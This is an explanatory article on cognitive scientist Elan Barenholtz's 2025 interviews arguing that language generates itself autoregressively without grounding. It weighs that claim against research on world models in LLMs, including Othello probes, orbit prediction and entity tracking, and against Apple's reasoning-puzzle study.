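# Elan Barenholtz's 2025 interviews on autoregressive language

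## The recorded interviews and the terms they use

Elan Barenholtz is a cognitive scientist at Florida Atlantic University. In interviews and talks, mostly from the summer of 2025, Barenholtz argued that language continues itself from its own internal structure, in people as in large language models. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This contradicts the old and fairly natural view that a speaker has a thought about the world and then finds the words for it.

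In Thoughtforms Life's *Discussion #1 with Elan Barenholtz*, a recorded conversation with the biologist Michael Levin, Barenholtz says that for most of his career he would have called himself a vision scientist. He built computational models of sight, broadly Bayesian ones, in which perceiving means inferring what is probably out there from incomplete evidence. As a graduate student he kept hearing that neural networks were not going to work. Networks that could label images changed his mind around 2013 and 2014. Later, image generators seemed to grasp the subtext and even the humor in a written prompt, which convinced him that they understood language. When LLMs arrived, he was struck by how little they do. They take a sequence of text, work out how it should continue, add the next piece and run again. He calls this realization an epiphany, and he concluded from it that language needs nothing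 outside itself to continue.

### The recordings

No interview with Barenholtz has turned up on Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), Tim Scarfe's podcast on AI and cognitive science, though readers may see one attributed to it. The podcast's episode list has no entry with him from 4 January 2025 onward, and a newer copy has none up to 10 August 2026. The list covers only the podcast feed, so the show could have posted an interview only to YouTube. Two MLST episodes from 2025 covered similar questions, one with Christopher Summerfield on 17 June and one with Jeff Beck on 31 December. Beck argued that language models lack the physical grounding that gives symbols their meaning.

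Barenholtz's long interview is with Curt Jaimungal, host of the podcast Theories of Everything. *Elan Barenholtz* (Theories of Everything, 2025) was released on 13 June 2025 and runs for two and a half hours. A conversation with Addy Cha and William Hahn, a colleague at Florida Atlantic, followed on 19 June. On 3 July, Barenholtz joined Levin and the consciousness researcher Andrés Gómez Emilsson for a discussion at the University of Toronto, which Levin Lab's *Presentations* lists as an hour and six minutes long. Barenholtz and Hahn also sat on a Toronto panel that Jaimungal moderated for the event organizer ekkolápto, some time after the June interview.

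Later that summer the conversations moved toward computation in general. In July, Barenholtz's lab at Florida Atlantic, MPCR, posted a notice titled *What Does Wolfram's Cellular Automata Tell Us About Language?* about a salon conversation with Dugan Hammock of the Wolfram Institute. (Cellular automata are grids of cells that follow simple local rules and can produce very complicated patterns.) In August, Barenholtz gave the *Beyond Words* interview and a talk at the Wolfram Institute, whose participants included Hahn, Hammock and Daniel Van Zant.

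The date of that talk is slightly uncertain. MPCR's *Barenholtz at Wolfram Institute* has 12 August 2025 in its web address and no date in its text, but it mentions a presentation that Van Zant gave the day after the talk, so the talk may have taken place a little earlier. The 57-minute recording with Levin is undated, but Barenholtz refers in it to the Toronto discussion with Gómez Emilsson, so it took place after 3 July 2025. He also says there that his epiphany was about a year and a half old. If so, it came no earlier than about the start of 2024, well after the first wave of excitement over chatbots.

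The conversation with Levin is the only one of these recordings with a full transcript to hand, so it is the best place to check what Barenholtz said. The transcript was produced by a machine, and Thoughtforms Life warns of errors. Some are harmless, such as "anthropods" for Levin's anthrobots, tiny living robots made of human cells. One passage could mislead readers about Barenholtz's position. He says there are solid reasons to think that human language works as the models do, but the next sentence has him saying "that's totally different from the way humans do language", and the one after that returns to the original claim. Either the software garbled something or Barenholtz was voicing an objection, and quoting the middle sentence alone would reverse his view.

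The other recordings come with summaries of varying quality. The Theories of Everything interview has a short description and twenty timed chapter titles. One of these, "The Grounded Thesis of Language", contradicts the thesis, which is that language is ungrounded. In *The Theory That Shatters Language Itself*, Jaimungal promises listeners an account of why brains mirror the structure of LLMs "(exactly), according to Barenholtz". Barenholtz was more careful with Levin, saying he was not suggesting that the brain literally cuts language into the units the models use. A host's description is weak evidence of a guest's position. The abstract of the Wolfram Institute talk is better evidence because it sets out definitions in the first person, and so are the essays Barenholtz published on *Elan's Substack* over the same months, including "Beyond Prediction" in July and "Auto-Autoregression" in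 September.

Even a perfect transcript shows only what a speaker claims. For example, Barenholtz tells Levin about experiments in which transformers, the type of network behind most LLMs, failed to learn number sequences such as Fibonacci's. He takes this as strong evidence that the models can learn only structure already in the data. But he doesn't give the model size, the amount of training data or a score, so nobody could repeat the experiments from his description, and the exchange is very little evidence about transformers themselves. Levin was not immediately persuaded. He replied that his own group had seen very simple rules produce behavior that nobody expected, and said the question was empirical.

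### Tokens and the autoregressive formula

An LLM reads and writes in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word: "feeds" might be a single token, or the model might split it into "feed" and "s". Autoregression means producing a sequence one item at a time, each chosen in the light of the items already produced. For a text of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ, the formula is

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

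The vertical bar means "given", so the probability of the whole text is the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it.

Suppose the only text in the world is two sentences, "Anna feeds her dog" and "Ben feeds his cat", and every word is one token. The word "feeds" is followed once by "her" and once by "his", so after "feeds" alone each has a probability of 1/2. One more word of history makes the next word certain, because only "her" follows "Anna feeds" and its probability is therefore 1.

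The same counting gives the probability of a whole sentence. Half of the sentences begin with "Anna", and from there every step is certain, so "Anna feeds her dog" has a probability of 1/2 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1/2. A model that could see only the latest word would do worse. It would still start with "Anna" half the time, but at "feeds" it would have forgotten who was doing the feeding, and the product would be 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4. The lost probability goes to sentences that mix the two originals:

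| Sentence | Model sees all earlier words | Model sees only the latest word |
|---|---|---|
| Anna feeds her dog | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Ben feeds his cat | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Anna feeds his cat | 0 | 1/4 |
| Ben feeds her dog | 0 | 1/4 |

The formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any sequence, not just language, including weather records and lottery numbers. LLMs surprised people, including Barenholtz, because a network can estimate the factors on the right-hand side well enough to write coherent pages. Any argument about language or the brain has to start from that success, since the formula would be true even if every LLM produced gibberish.

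Barenholtz dislikes the word "prediction" for this process. He tells Levin that prediction implies trying to get something external right, as a forecaster does with the weather, and he prefers to speak of how a sequence should continue. The point is reasonable for an LLM generating text, because there is no true next word for it to match. During training there is one, the next word of the text that somebody wrote, and training adjusts the network according to how much probability it gave that word.

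The abstract that the Wolfram Institute published for the August talk adds two terms that Barenholtz chose. He uses "autogeneration" for the property a body of language has when its internal structure contains the rules for continuing it. This is a static property of the text, whereas autoregression is a process that unfolds in time. In the toy corpus, autogeneration would mean that the two sentences already fix what follows "Anna feeds", and autoregression would be writing "her" and then "dog". The structure can be used without autoregression. Barenholtz grants in the Levin conversation that a diffusion model, which predicts many tokens at once, could draw on it without going word by word, though he thinks that people do go word by word.

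The other term is "non-Markovian", which describes a process whose next step depends on its earlier history, not only its latest state. The right-hand column of the table shows a Markovian model, and the column beside it a non-Markovian one. According to the abstract, autogeneration is impossible without this dependence on earlier history. Whether a process is Markovian, however, depends on what counts as a "state". For the toy corpus, a memory of two words would be enough. An LLM can process only a limited stretch of text at a time, and if that whole stretch counts as its current state, the LLM is Markovian too. Barenholtz's contrast is with models that use only a small fixed neighborhood of words, and in that sense it holds.

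### Embeddings, grounding and world models

Counting fails when a new name appears. "Clara" isn't in the two-sentence corpus, so there are no continuations of "Clara feeds" to count. The table also shows that the model that sees everything can only repeat the two sentences it started from. Real LLMs overcome both problems largely through embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that places a token relative to all the others according to how it is used. If a larger body of text had used "Clara" much as it used "Anna", the two names would have similar embeddings, and the network could apply what it had learned about one to the other. "Her" would then be a likely continuation of "Clara feeds", even if those two words had never appeared together in the training text.

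Replacing each word in the corpus with an arbitrary code, such as 17 for "dog" and 4 for "feeds", would leave every probability unchanged, because the calculation involves no actual dog. The problem of grounding is how words connect to the things, perceptions or actions they are about. When Barenholtz calls language ungrounded, he means that it works through relations among tokens and that words do not pick out things in the world in the way philosophers have usually supposed.

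Barenholtz tells Levin that what we perceive can feed into language. In his example, he sees Levin and says so. Sight supplies something like a prompt, much as a picture can serve as input to an LLM that also handles images, and language then continues by its own logic. The Theories of Everything description makes a stronger claim, that language is "disconnected from the external world".

A world model is an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and changes, which a system uses to predict or act. A system with a world model of Anna's household might represent that there is one dog, that it gets hungry, and that feeding it makes it less hungry. It could then work out that the dog will be hungry if Anna is away for the weekend. The table of word counts could not, since it has no entry for hunger or for weekends. It is much less obvious whether an LLM has a world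 model. It has been trained on an enormous number of sentences about dogs, hunger and people going away, and a network could get good at continuing such sentences by building some internal representation of the situations they describe. Barenholtz holds that language does not need a world model. Researchers can look inside LLMs to test whether they form one anyway.

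## The argument from language models to human language

Barenholtz argues that because LLMs learn from text and write fluently, the relations among words must be enough to continue language. Since people use the same language, he concludes that they probably produce it in the same way. In the Thoughtforms Life conversation he told Levin that if language can continue itself, "then that's how it's operating in us as well", and he admitted that this was very controversial. The claims about text have much better support than the claims about people.

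### What LLMs reveal about text

In *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (May 2026), Barenholtz asks readers to imagine archaeologists who dig up clay tablets in a lost script. Nobody can translate the tablets, but someone finds an algorithm that computes the right side of each one from the left. The archaeologists would have learned something important about the script without knowing what any symbol meant. Barenholtz thinks LLMs have put us in this position with our own writing.

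The tablets have the property of autogeneration. Barenholtz attributes this property to language, and compares transformers to jello, which takes the shape of its mold. A model learns from a finite body of text but can keep producing sentences that nobody has written before. He told Levin that LLMs have made this property of language "incontrovertible".

The term "autogeneration" covers less than its definition suggests. Barenholtz calls the rule for continuing the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on) external, although one could easily say that the sequence contains it, since each number is the sum of the two before it. He reported that transformers failed on such sequences. Language seems to differ because its words recur. "Feeds" appears in a huge number of sentences with similar neighbors, so a network can learn what tends to follow it, whereas 144 appears only once in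 the Fibonacci sequence, which leaves no pattern of use to learn. Autogeneration therefore has to mean that the statistics of how tokens are used are enough to continue the text.

Developers now train LLMs not only on text but also on images, on people's ratings of their answers, and on whether their answers and actions turned out to be correct. The abilities of a current chatbot are therefore poor evidence of what a model can learn from text alone. Barenholtz's argument can rest instead on earlier models, which were already writing fluent prose when they had only learned to predict the next token of text.

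Barenholtz's comparison of a picture to a prompt describes only how a finished model uses pictures, and doesn't address whether training on pictures changed what the model learned about words. No known reply from him addresses human feedback or training on results.

### Why text has this structure

Barenholtz told a skeptical reader in his Substack comments that if language ran on some other mechanism, such as syntax or grounding, its built-in structure would be unaccounted for and "extremely surprising". But there is a fairly ordinary explanation, which is that text picks up patterns from the things people write about. Light travels faster than sound, so people who describe storms they have seen will tend to mention lightning first, and a model that has never seen or heard anything can learn from their accounts to write "thunder" after "lightning".

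*Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* puts the objection more harshly. It argues that LLMs pass the text-only Turing test by cheating with a vast database of texts "produced by grounded human heads". Grounding the words themselves would require a robot's ability to sense and act on the things they refer to.

Barenholtz's general answer on grounding is that perception prompts language from outside. He also argues that an embedding has "no content at the address", only a position relative to other words. Neither answer addresses the narrower point that text may have inherited its structure from a world its writers could perceive, and no direct reply to that has turned up. Bishop and Cowley (2026) allow for that possibility in *How Do I Know What to Say Next?* by treating the training text as traces of past human activity.

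Both sides could be right, because they are partly answering different questions. An LLM writes "thunder" using relations among tokens, without observing a storm. How those relations got into the text is a separate, historical question. Causal theories of reference in philosophy hold that a word can refer to something through the history of its use, and on such a theory even an LLM's words might have some connection to the world. Barenholtz's evidence is only about the process, so it doesn't establish the claim in the subtitle of his 2026 essay, "The meaning of words is not grounded in the world".

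Levin approached the question differently. He looks for what he calls free lunches, cases where a system solves problems that nobody designed, trained or selected it to solve. Barenholtz asked whether LLMs were an example. Levin answered that they are too complicated for a clean argument, because people will say that the ability was implicit in the training data. That objection would undermine the example for Levin, but it is close to Barenholtz's own thesis.

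Levin also compared language to an embryo, which develops by its own program but with some influence from its surroundings and evolutionary history. This was about as close as he came to asking about grounding. His most pointed question was how to recognize language in an unfamiliar set of signals. Barenholtz knew of no clear criteria and said they might have to invent some. Without such criteria, it will be hard to test Barenholtz's suggestion that similar structures exist elsewhere in nature, perhaps even in cells.

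### From text to people

A machine that writes fluently by using relations among words doesn't show that brains write that way, because different methods can produce the same result. A pupil can get 56 for 7 × 8 by remembering the multiplication table or by adding up eight sevens, and the answer doesn't reveal which method the pupil used. Barenholtz accepts part of this argument. Bishop and Cowley quote him as writing that "it's not that the brain is literally an LLM", only that the brain may exploit the same structure.

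One reply appeals to Ockham's razor. *Memory Isn't Real*, an unsigned essay whose argument closely matches a talk by Barenholtz, says that if language is already organized for sequential prediction, it would be odd for brains to ignore this and use a completely different method. In an evolutionary version of the argument, Barenholtz told Levin that people created language and that the brain is unlikely to have gained the ability to continue sequences from nothing, so older mental functions probably worked by continuation too.

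He also cites evidence from people. In the Substack comments, he points out that people produce and understand speech bit by bit, that unpredictable words take more effort, and that readers stumble over garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", whose opening words suggest the wrong structure. He adds that brain scans show patterns resembling LLM embeddings. The abstract for the keynote *LLMs and the Brain* also lists priming (recent exposure to something makes a related response more likely), the stronger influence of recent items, the limits of short-term memory, and confabulation.

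Most of this fits rival theories about as well. A speaker must say words in some order, whatever the brain did beforehand. *Sequence as output, not limitation* argues that a string of words is an output format for event structures that the brain builds hierarchically. On that view, someone about to say "Anna feeds her dog" starts with an event that has a feeder and a fed, and then also puts it into words bit by bit.

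Evidence of planning may not separate the theories. *Memory Isn't Real* cites research by Anthropic in which a model's internal activity was sensitive to words several steps ahead. The writer argues that this isn't planning in the usual sense, because each token still comes from a single computation, and that likely futures simply leave a trace in the present choice. That may be right, but if word-by-word generation can include that much foresight, it is hard to tell from the outside whether a speaker planned a sentence.

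One Substack reader raised the question of learning by quoting the psychologist Keith Holyoak, who notes that LLMs receive orders of magnitude more training data than a person does. Barenholtz replied that current training methods are crude, that children get a richer mix of sights and sounds in a setting where they can act, and that how a network comes to be trained may not matter much anyway. The point about children is awkward for him, because if seeing and doing let a child learn from so little language, they probably also help shape how the child uses words.

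Another reader, who had worked in language learning, objected that learners try to understand other people, not guess their next word. Barenholtz answered that people probably do predict what comes next, and get feedback when they are right or wrong, without noticing. The reader also asked whether a human token would be a phoneme, a word or something else. Barenholtz said he had no answer, and that the choice might be somewhat arbitrary so long as the brain represents discrete symbols and their statistics.

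By the following summer he was more cautious. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, measured how far back the arrangement of earlier words helps to predict later ones. He used ten collections of writing and speech from six language families. From the middle of each document he took 30 tokens, and an LLM calculated how surprising they were given the previous 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 tokens. He then repeated the calculation with the earlier tokens in scrambled order. Scrambling keeps the vocabulary and the topic, so the difference between the two results isolates the benefit of word order. Per token, that benefit P fell with distance d roughly as

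P(d) ∝ 1/d^1.04

A token 100 back therefore helps about a tenth as much as a token 10 back. But the stretch from 100 to 1,000 tokens back contributes about as much in total as the stretch from 10 to 100, because it contains ten times as many tokens. The effect disappeared in random text, and neither DNA nor protein sequences showed the same regular decline.

Barenholtz writes that the simplest reading is that people also generate language autoregressively, but he calls this an interpretation and says that hierarchical planning or retrieval from memory could conceivably produce the same curve. Evidence from LLMs doesn't settle the question either. They learned from human text, so reproducing the law shows only that they have learned it. This is essentially the pupil objection, which he now accepts, although in 2025 the success of LLMs was his main reason for thinking that people work the same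 way.

Barenholtz proposes scrambling the words either 10 to 20 or 100 to 110 tokens before a target word and measuring how much longer readers look at the target. He predicts that the delay will shrink with distance at about the rate in the formula. A sudden drop at some fixed distance would instead suggest a separate working-memory store with limited capacity. Even if his prediction holds, the test measures only reading, and speakers might do something different.

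### Perception, feeling and action

Barenholtz thinks a person is more than a language system. In the Substack comments, he calls the loops connecting sensing and moving "inherently world-representational and non-symbolic" and describes an internal LLM alongside a feeling "animal" intelligence. *This totally nails it* (Bownds, 2025) reprints a more lyrical version from the Substack: "Language runs in us—on us—but it's not us."

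This is hard to reconcile with what he told Levin about the brain as a whole. Many neuroscientists favor predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and corrects its errors. Barenholtz rejects this theory and thinks the brain generates the next useful output without trying to match an external process. If a cup slips off a table, then under predictive processing the brain estimates where the cup is going. On Barenholtz's account, it produces a movement that continues the situation usefully. But on both accounts, whether the movement succeeds depends on where the cup goes, so a brain that reliably catches cups may well need information about where they will be. It is also hard to see how sensorimotor loops can represent the world if the brain isn't modeling anything external.

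If language and perception are separate, something has to connect them. Bishop and Cowley summarize Barenholtz's recent answer, which is that language produces imagery, the brain compares the imagery with what it perceives, and movement follows. The sentence "there is a chair in the living room" might lead one listener to move the chair and another to ask why it matters. If a listener pictures the chair but finds an empty room, the comparison fails, and most people would say the sentence was false. The comparison connects words to things, which is what grounding means, although Barenholtz can reply that this connection lies outside the language system. In that case, "ungrounded" describes only one part of a person, which is a much milder claim than the Theories of Everything description of language as "disconnected from the external world".

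The chapter titles of Jaimungal's interview suggest that it covered these subjects at some length. "The Problem of Qualia and Language" starts at 19:48, "Bridging Language and Action" at 23:35, and another chapter on meaning and action at 44:17. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a burn feels. Jaimungal's questions and Barenholtz's answers cannot be quoted without a transcript.

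Levin didn't ask about qualia. The closest thing to a documented answer is on Substack, where a reader asked whether animals and babies who can't yet speak feel no pain. Barenholtz said he had addressed the essay to the internal LLM, which exists alongside the part that feels. So he apparently places feeling outside language. This would explain how an LLM can use the word "pain" correctly without hurting. It doesn't explain how an animal's pain gets into words, although he suggested in another reply that poetry may be the non-linguistic systems' attempt to communicate more than they usually can.

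### Remembering as generating

*Memory Isn't Real* opens with a relative asking the writer about the death penalty. The writer answered with a detailed opinion, despite never having given the question much conscious thought, and concludes that the opinion may not have existed until somebody asked for it.

LLMs are the model for this. When asked for the Pledge of Allegiance, an LLM produces "I", adds it to the input, produces "pledge", and continues in the same way. According to the essay, no complete copy of the pledge is stored in the network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Human memory may be similar. You can picture your mother's smile, and just as easily picture her cartwheeling into a ball pit, which you presumably never saw. The writer takes this ease as a sign that the brain generates both pictures on the spot.

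Barenholtz made the same case in a 33-minute talk that circulated in June 2025. Ludditus transcribed long passages of it in *So-called neuroscientist* to mock them. Barenholtz says that the picture of your mother "doesn't exist anywhere in the system" until the right input produces it. He doesn't reject the existing research on learning, and he grants that "memory" is a fair word if it means that past changes in a system affect what it does later.

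That is a large concession. A model that had never encountered the pledge couldn't recite it word for word, so training must have left something specific to the pledge in the weights. A program has to reconstruct readable sentences from a compressed file, but people still say that the file stores the text. The LLM example rules out a memory kept as a finished copy, but it doesn't rule out other ways of storing information.

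If memories are generated, a person also needs some way to tell the smile that happened from the cartwheel that didn't. *Learning Sequence Models Through Consolidation* describes a model of memory that uses both storage and generation. In this model, the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, first encodes a sequence of events. Replaying the sequence then trains a second network to predict each next item. The simulations use GPT-2, an early LLM, as the second network. The model memorizes stories and distorts them toward their gist, much as people do. *Memory Isn't Real* offers the malleability of memories as evidence for generation, but memories can be malleable even if the brain also stores them.

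### Is language non-Markovian?

Barenholtz extends his account to working memory, the ability to keep something in mind for a few seconds. In the talk he points out that what he said ten or twenty words ago still influences what he says next. He calls this influence non-Markovian and says that it is working memory, with no separate store. *Thinking about Thinking* (2025) argues independently that transformers show how networks can create a context in time, and that something similar happens in brains.

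An LLM's next token depends on far more than the last one, but the LLM is still Markovian if its state is its whole context window, the text it can process at once. In the few lines of code that Sloan, in *Winter Garden*, gives for such models, each step uses only the current window. If Sₜ stands for that window at step t, then

P(Sₜ₊₁ | S₁, …, Sₜ) = P(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ)

Earlier windows add nothing, because whatever still matters is in the current one.

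Barenholtz could fairly answer that such a state is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are about 10^4,699 possible states, so nobody could build the model by counting what follows each one. His 2026 measurements support this practical point because they show that earlier words still help prediction at distances approaching 1,000 tokens. They don't show that language has no Markovian description, because a process with a memory of 1,024 tokens could reproduce everything he measured.

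The claim in the Wolfram Institute abstract that autogeneration has to be non-Markovian is false if taken literally. A list that repeats the days of the week is a simple counterexample. "Tuesday" always follows "Monday", so the latest word is enough to continue the list forever, and the list itself contains the rule. Barenholtz would probably reply that the list lacks the "meaningful global topology" he has in mind. Then the claim is about rich systems such as language, and it needs a definition of richness that doesn't already include long memory.

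The same question about states arises for the brain. If a word from twenty words ago affects what a speaker says now, something in the speaker's present brain must carry its influence, such as ongoing activity or a changed connection between cells. So although speech looks non-Markovian from the words alone, it may well be Markovian when the state of the brain is included.

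## Experiments on world models and reasoning

Experiments can test two of Barenholtz's claims. The first is that a system can generate language without a world model. The second is that LLMs reason badly on the same kinds of problems that people do, because they learned from what people wrote.

Barenholtz argued the first at length in "The End of the World (Models)", a Substack essay of 6 February 2026 subtitled "Generative Processing and the Illusion of the Internal Map". He restated it on 5 June in a shorter post, whose best example is video. A video generator makes scenes in which objects fall and collide, although nobody has given it a gravity constant or a list of solid objects. It produces each frame from the previous ones. He argues that it can do this because physics shaped the footage the model learned from, and that the "fingerprints" in the data are all a generator needs.

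Barenholtz concludes that models that predict the next frame contain nothing like a simulator or an inner scene, but this doesn't follow from how they are built. LLMs learn grammar without anyone programming it in, and a network could likewise form a simulator during training if that helped it predict the next frame. Researchers can find out only by examining the network's internals or by testing which new tasks it learns easily.

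### Othello, orbits and boxes

The best-known experiments use Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's. A list of at most 60 squares records a whole game. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to continue such lists with legal moves, without showing it a board. They then trained a probe, a much simpler network, to work out the board position from the transformer's internal activity. The probe was highly accurate. By altering the transformer's activity to match a different position, the researchers could change which moves it made.

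Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that an even simpler probe works if it labels pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models and reported recovering the board with up to 99% accuracy. The Othello network uses its internal board to choose moves, so it seems to have a world model.

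In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) set a harder test. Newton's laws explain orbits, but physicists can also apply them to unrelated problems. A network with a genuine world model should likewise quickly learn new tasks that depend on the same facts.

They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would go next. It accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions it hadn't seen. Then they trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

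F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. A program that searches for formulas found a different law behind the network's answers in each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which ignores distance altogether. The same program recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

The test may be slightly harsh. Force depends on a planet's mass, but a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around a sun, so working out the mass would do little to help a network that only predicts paths. This doesn't explain why the network left out distance, because its input included the positions.

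Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello. They gave networks small new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. They then measured how similarly a network treated move lists that led to the same position, and how differently it treated lists that led to different positions. A perfect score is 1 on each measure. A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an identical transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the training had given no advantage. The trained networks tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed exactly the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often got discs wrong but still got the set of legal moves right.

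Much the same happens in language. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs descriptions of seven boxes, then instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and then a question about one box. If a model updated a representation of all the boxes as it read, a probe should find the whole arrangement at the end of the text. In CodeLlama-13B, the probe placed the mentioned objects in the correct boxes less than 30% of the time, against about 12% by chance. A probe for the contents of only the box named in the question was right nearly 90% of the time, against 50% by chance. The model seems to gather the relevant information only after it reads the question.

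The models use a rather crude shortcut for removals, tagging the removed object as something not to mention, whichever box the question is about. Tang and colleagues used this mechanism to predict mistakes that earlier tests had missed, and the models made them.

### Maps made from word statistics

Othello and the box puzzles are small artificial worlds, but Llama-2 is an LLM trained on ordinary text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark probed Llama-2 and recovered the rough coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures. They wrote that such models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

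In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran the analysis with static embeddings. A word's static embedding depends only on which words tend to occur near it, and is the same in every sentence. He averaged the embeddings of the words in a name and trained the same kind of probe on the result, so no network processed the name. He also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places or people that share a name. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the probe accounts for.

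| What the probe works from | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe), averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B, a small LLM | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Much of the "map" is available from word statistics alone. Places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, so their names appear in similar contexts. Knowing only each place's country would give an R² of about 0.96, and even Llama-2 orders places poorly within countries. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, every method predicted locations there less accurately than guessing the average position.

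Barenholtz reports that the article vectors match Pythia at predicting coordinates. Their R² is similar, but their typical error is twice as large, so Pythia is more accurate in a way that R² doesn't show. The article vectors also start with an advantage, because someone has already determined which place each name refers to. Barenholtz acknowledges this and says he isn't claiming that LLMs necessarily lack internal models of the world. The paper is much more careful than his June post.

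*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) helps explain where the maps come from. How often two place names occur together depends mostly on how far apart the places are, and the same goes for dates. The paper proves from this that, in simple word embeddings, places fall on a curved sheet and historical dates along a curve. The predictions also hold in LLMs. According to the paper, a model also uses this geometry to compute its output, which a probe alone cannot show.

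The Othello board counts against Barenholtz's flat statement that generative models contain nothing like an inner scene, because altering the model's internal board changes the moves it predicts. He can answer that the list of moves fixes the position on the board, so the internal board is just another structure in the sequence. This is true, but if every representation of the world also counts as structure in the data, no experiment could ever find a world model, and we would learn nothing about models from the claim that they lack one.

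The Othello and box results both better fit a narrower claim, that a network represents as much of the world as it needs to continue the sequence, and often no more.

The network can still need much more than fixed word associations. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) generated short stories in which somebody tidies a room by moving things between a box, a bag, a basket and a drawer. Some stories used invented objects, such as a "kel", or absurd ones, such as a volcano. The models identified where these objects ended up with accuracy within three percentage points of that for ordinary stories. The training text contains nothing useful about a "kel", so the models must have taken its location from the story. Averaged word vectors could not do this, because they are the same whether the kel moves from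 the box to the bag or from the bag to the box.

One of their measures is a bit lenient. It counts a model as correct if it gives the true ending more probability than a false one, and in some of the published examples the false ending names a container that the story hasn't mentioned. In those cases, a model might be counted as correct just because it prefers to repeat words from the story. But the larger models did about as well when they had to name the location themselves.

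### Choosing the rhyme first

In Barenholtz's account, speech involves little planning. "We begin sentences without knowing how they will end," Barenholtz wrote in May 2026, adding that we back out of grammatical constructions when they fail and that the logic of our own words sometimes leads us somewhere unexpected.

An LLM writing verse behaves differently. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". They found internal activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit" before the model began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

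The model still produced one token at a time, so the result doesn't contradict autoregression. But the intended last word shaped the words before it, which is a large part of what people mean by planning. When researchers swapped that intended word, the line changed, so "trace", the term in *Memory Isn't Real*, is too weak.

Barenholtz may be right about everyday talk, where people do lose track of what they are saying. But a poet looking for a rhyme presumably knows in advance how the line will end. Either way, judging his remark about people requires evidence from people.

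### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a test of LLMs that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten.

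Ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and both kinds failed completely beyond a certain difficulty. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. One model could make about a hundred correct moves in that puzzle but only a handful in a river-crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution.

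In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus treats the result as part of a deeper problem, the failure to form reliable models of the world. His example is a generated video in which a chess player reaches over and slides the opponent's pawn sideways. Barenholtz's argument about video also has to allow for such errors, though both men were discussing the generators available at the time.

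Other critics argued that the test was flawed. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travelers and a boat for three have no solution, yet Apple's scoring counted the models as failing them. Lawsen also argued that writing out every move for the largest towers would exceed the models' length limits, and found that models did well when he asked for a program that generates the moves.

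The complaint about impossible puzzles is correct, but the one about length applies only to the tallest towers. At about ten tokens a move, solving a ten-disk tower takes roughly 10,000 tokens, well within the limit.

However, a steady error rate can also produce a sudden collapse, because the solutions double in length with each disk. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and a single mistake spoils the answer. Its chance of solving the puzzle is then 0.999 raised to the number of moves, which is 88% for seven disks, 36% for ten and 2% for twelve. This can't explain why models failed early in short river crossings. Apple's researchers suspected that those puzzles are rarer in the training data, which would fit Barenholtz's account quite well.

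Barenholtz's reply, *LLMs are Doing What We Do. Maybe That's A Problem. Maybe not*, appeared on 8 June 2025. He argues that human thought is probably autoregressive, but that our memories are limited, so earlier thoughts lose influence over time. People therefore skip steps and give up. Their writing reflects this, so a model trained on it learns to stop where a person would.

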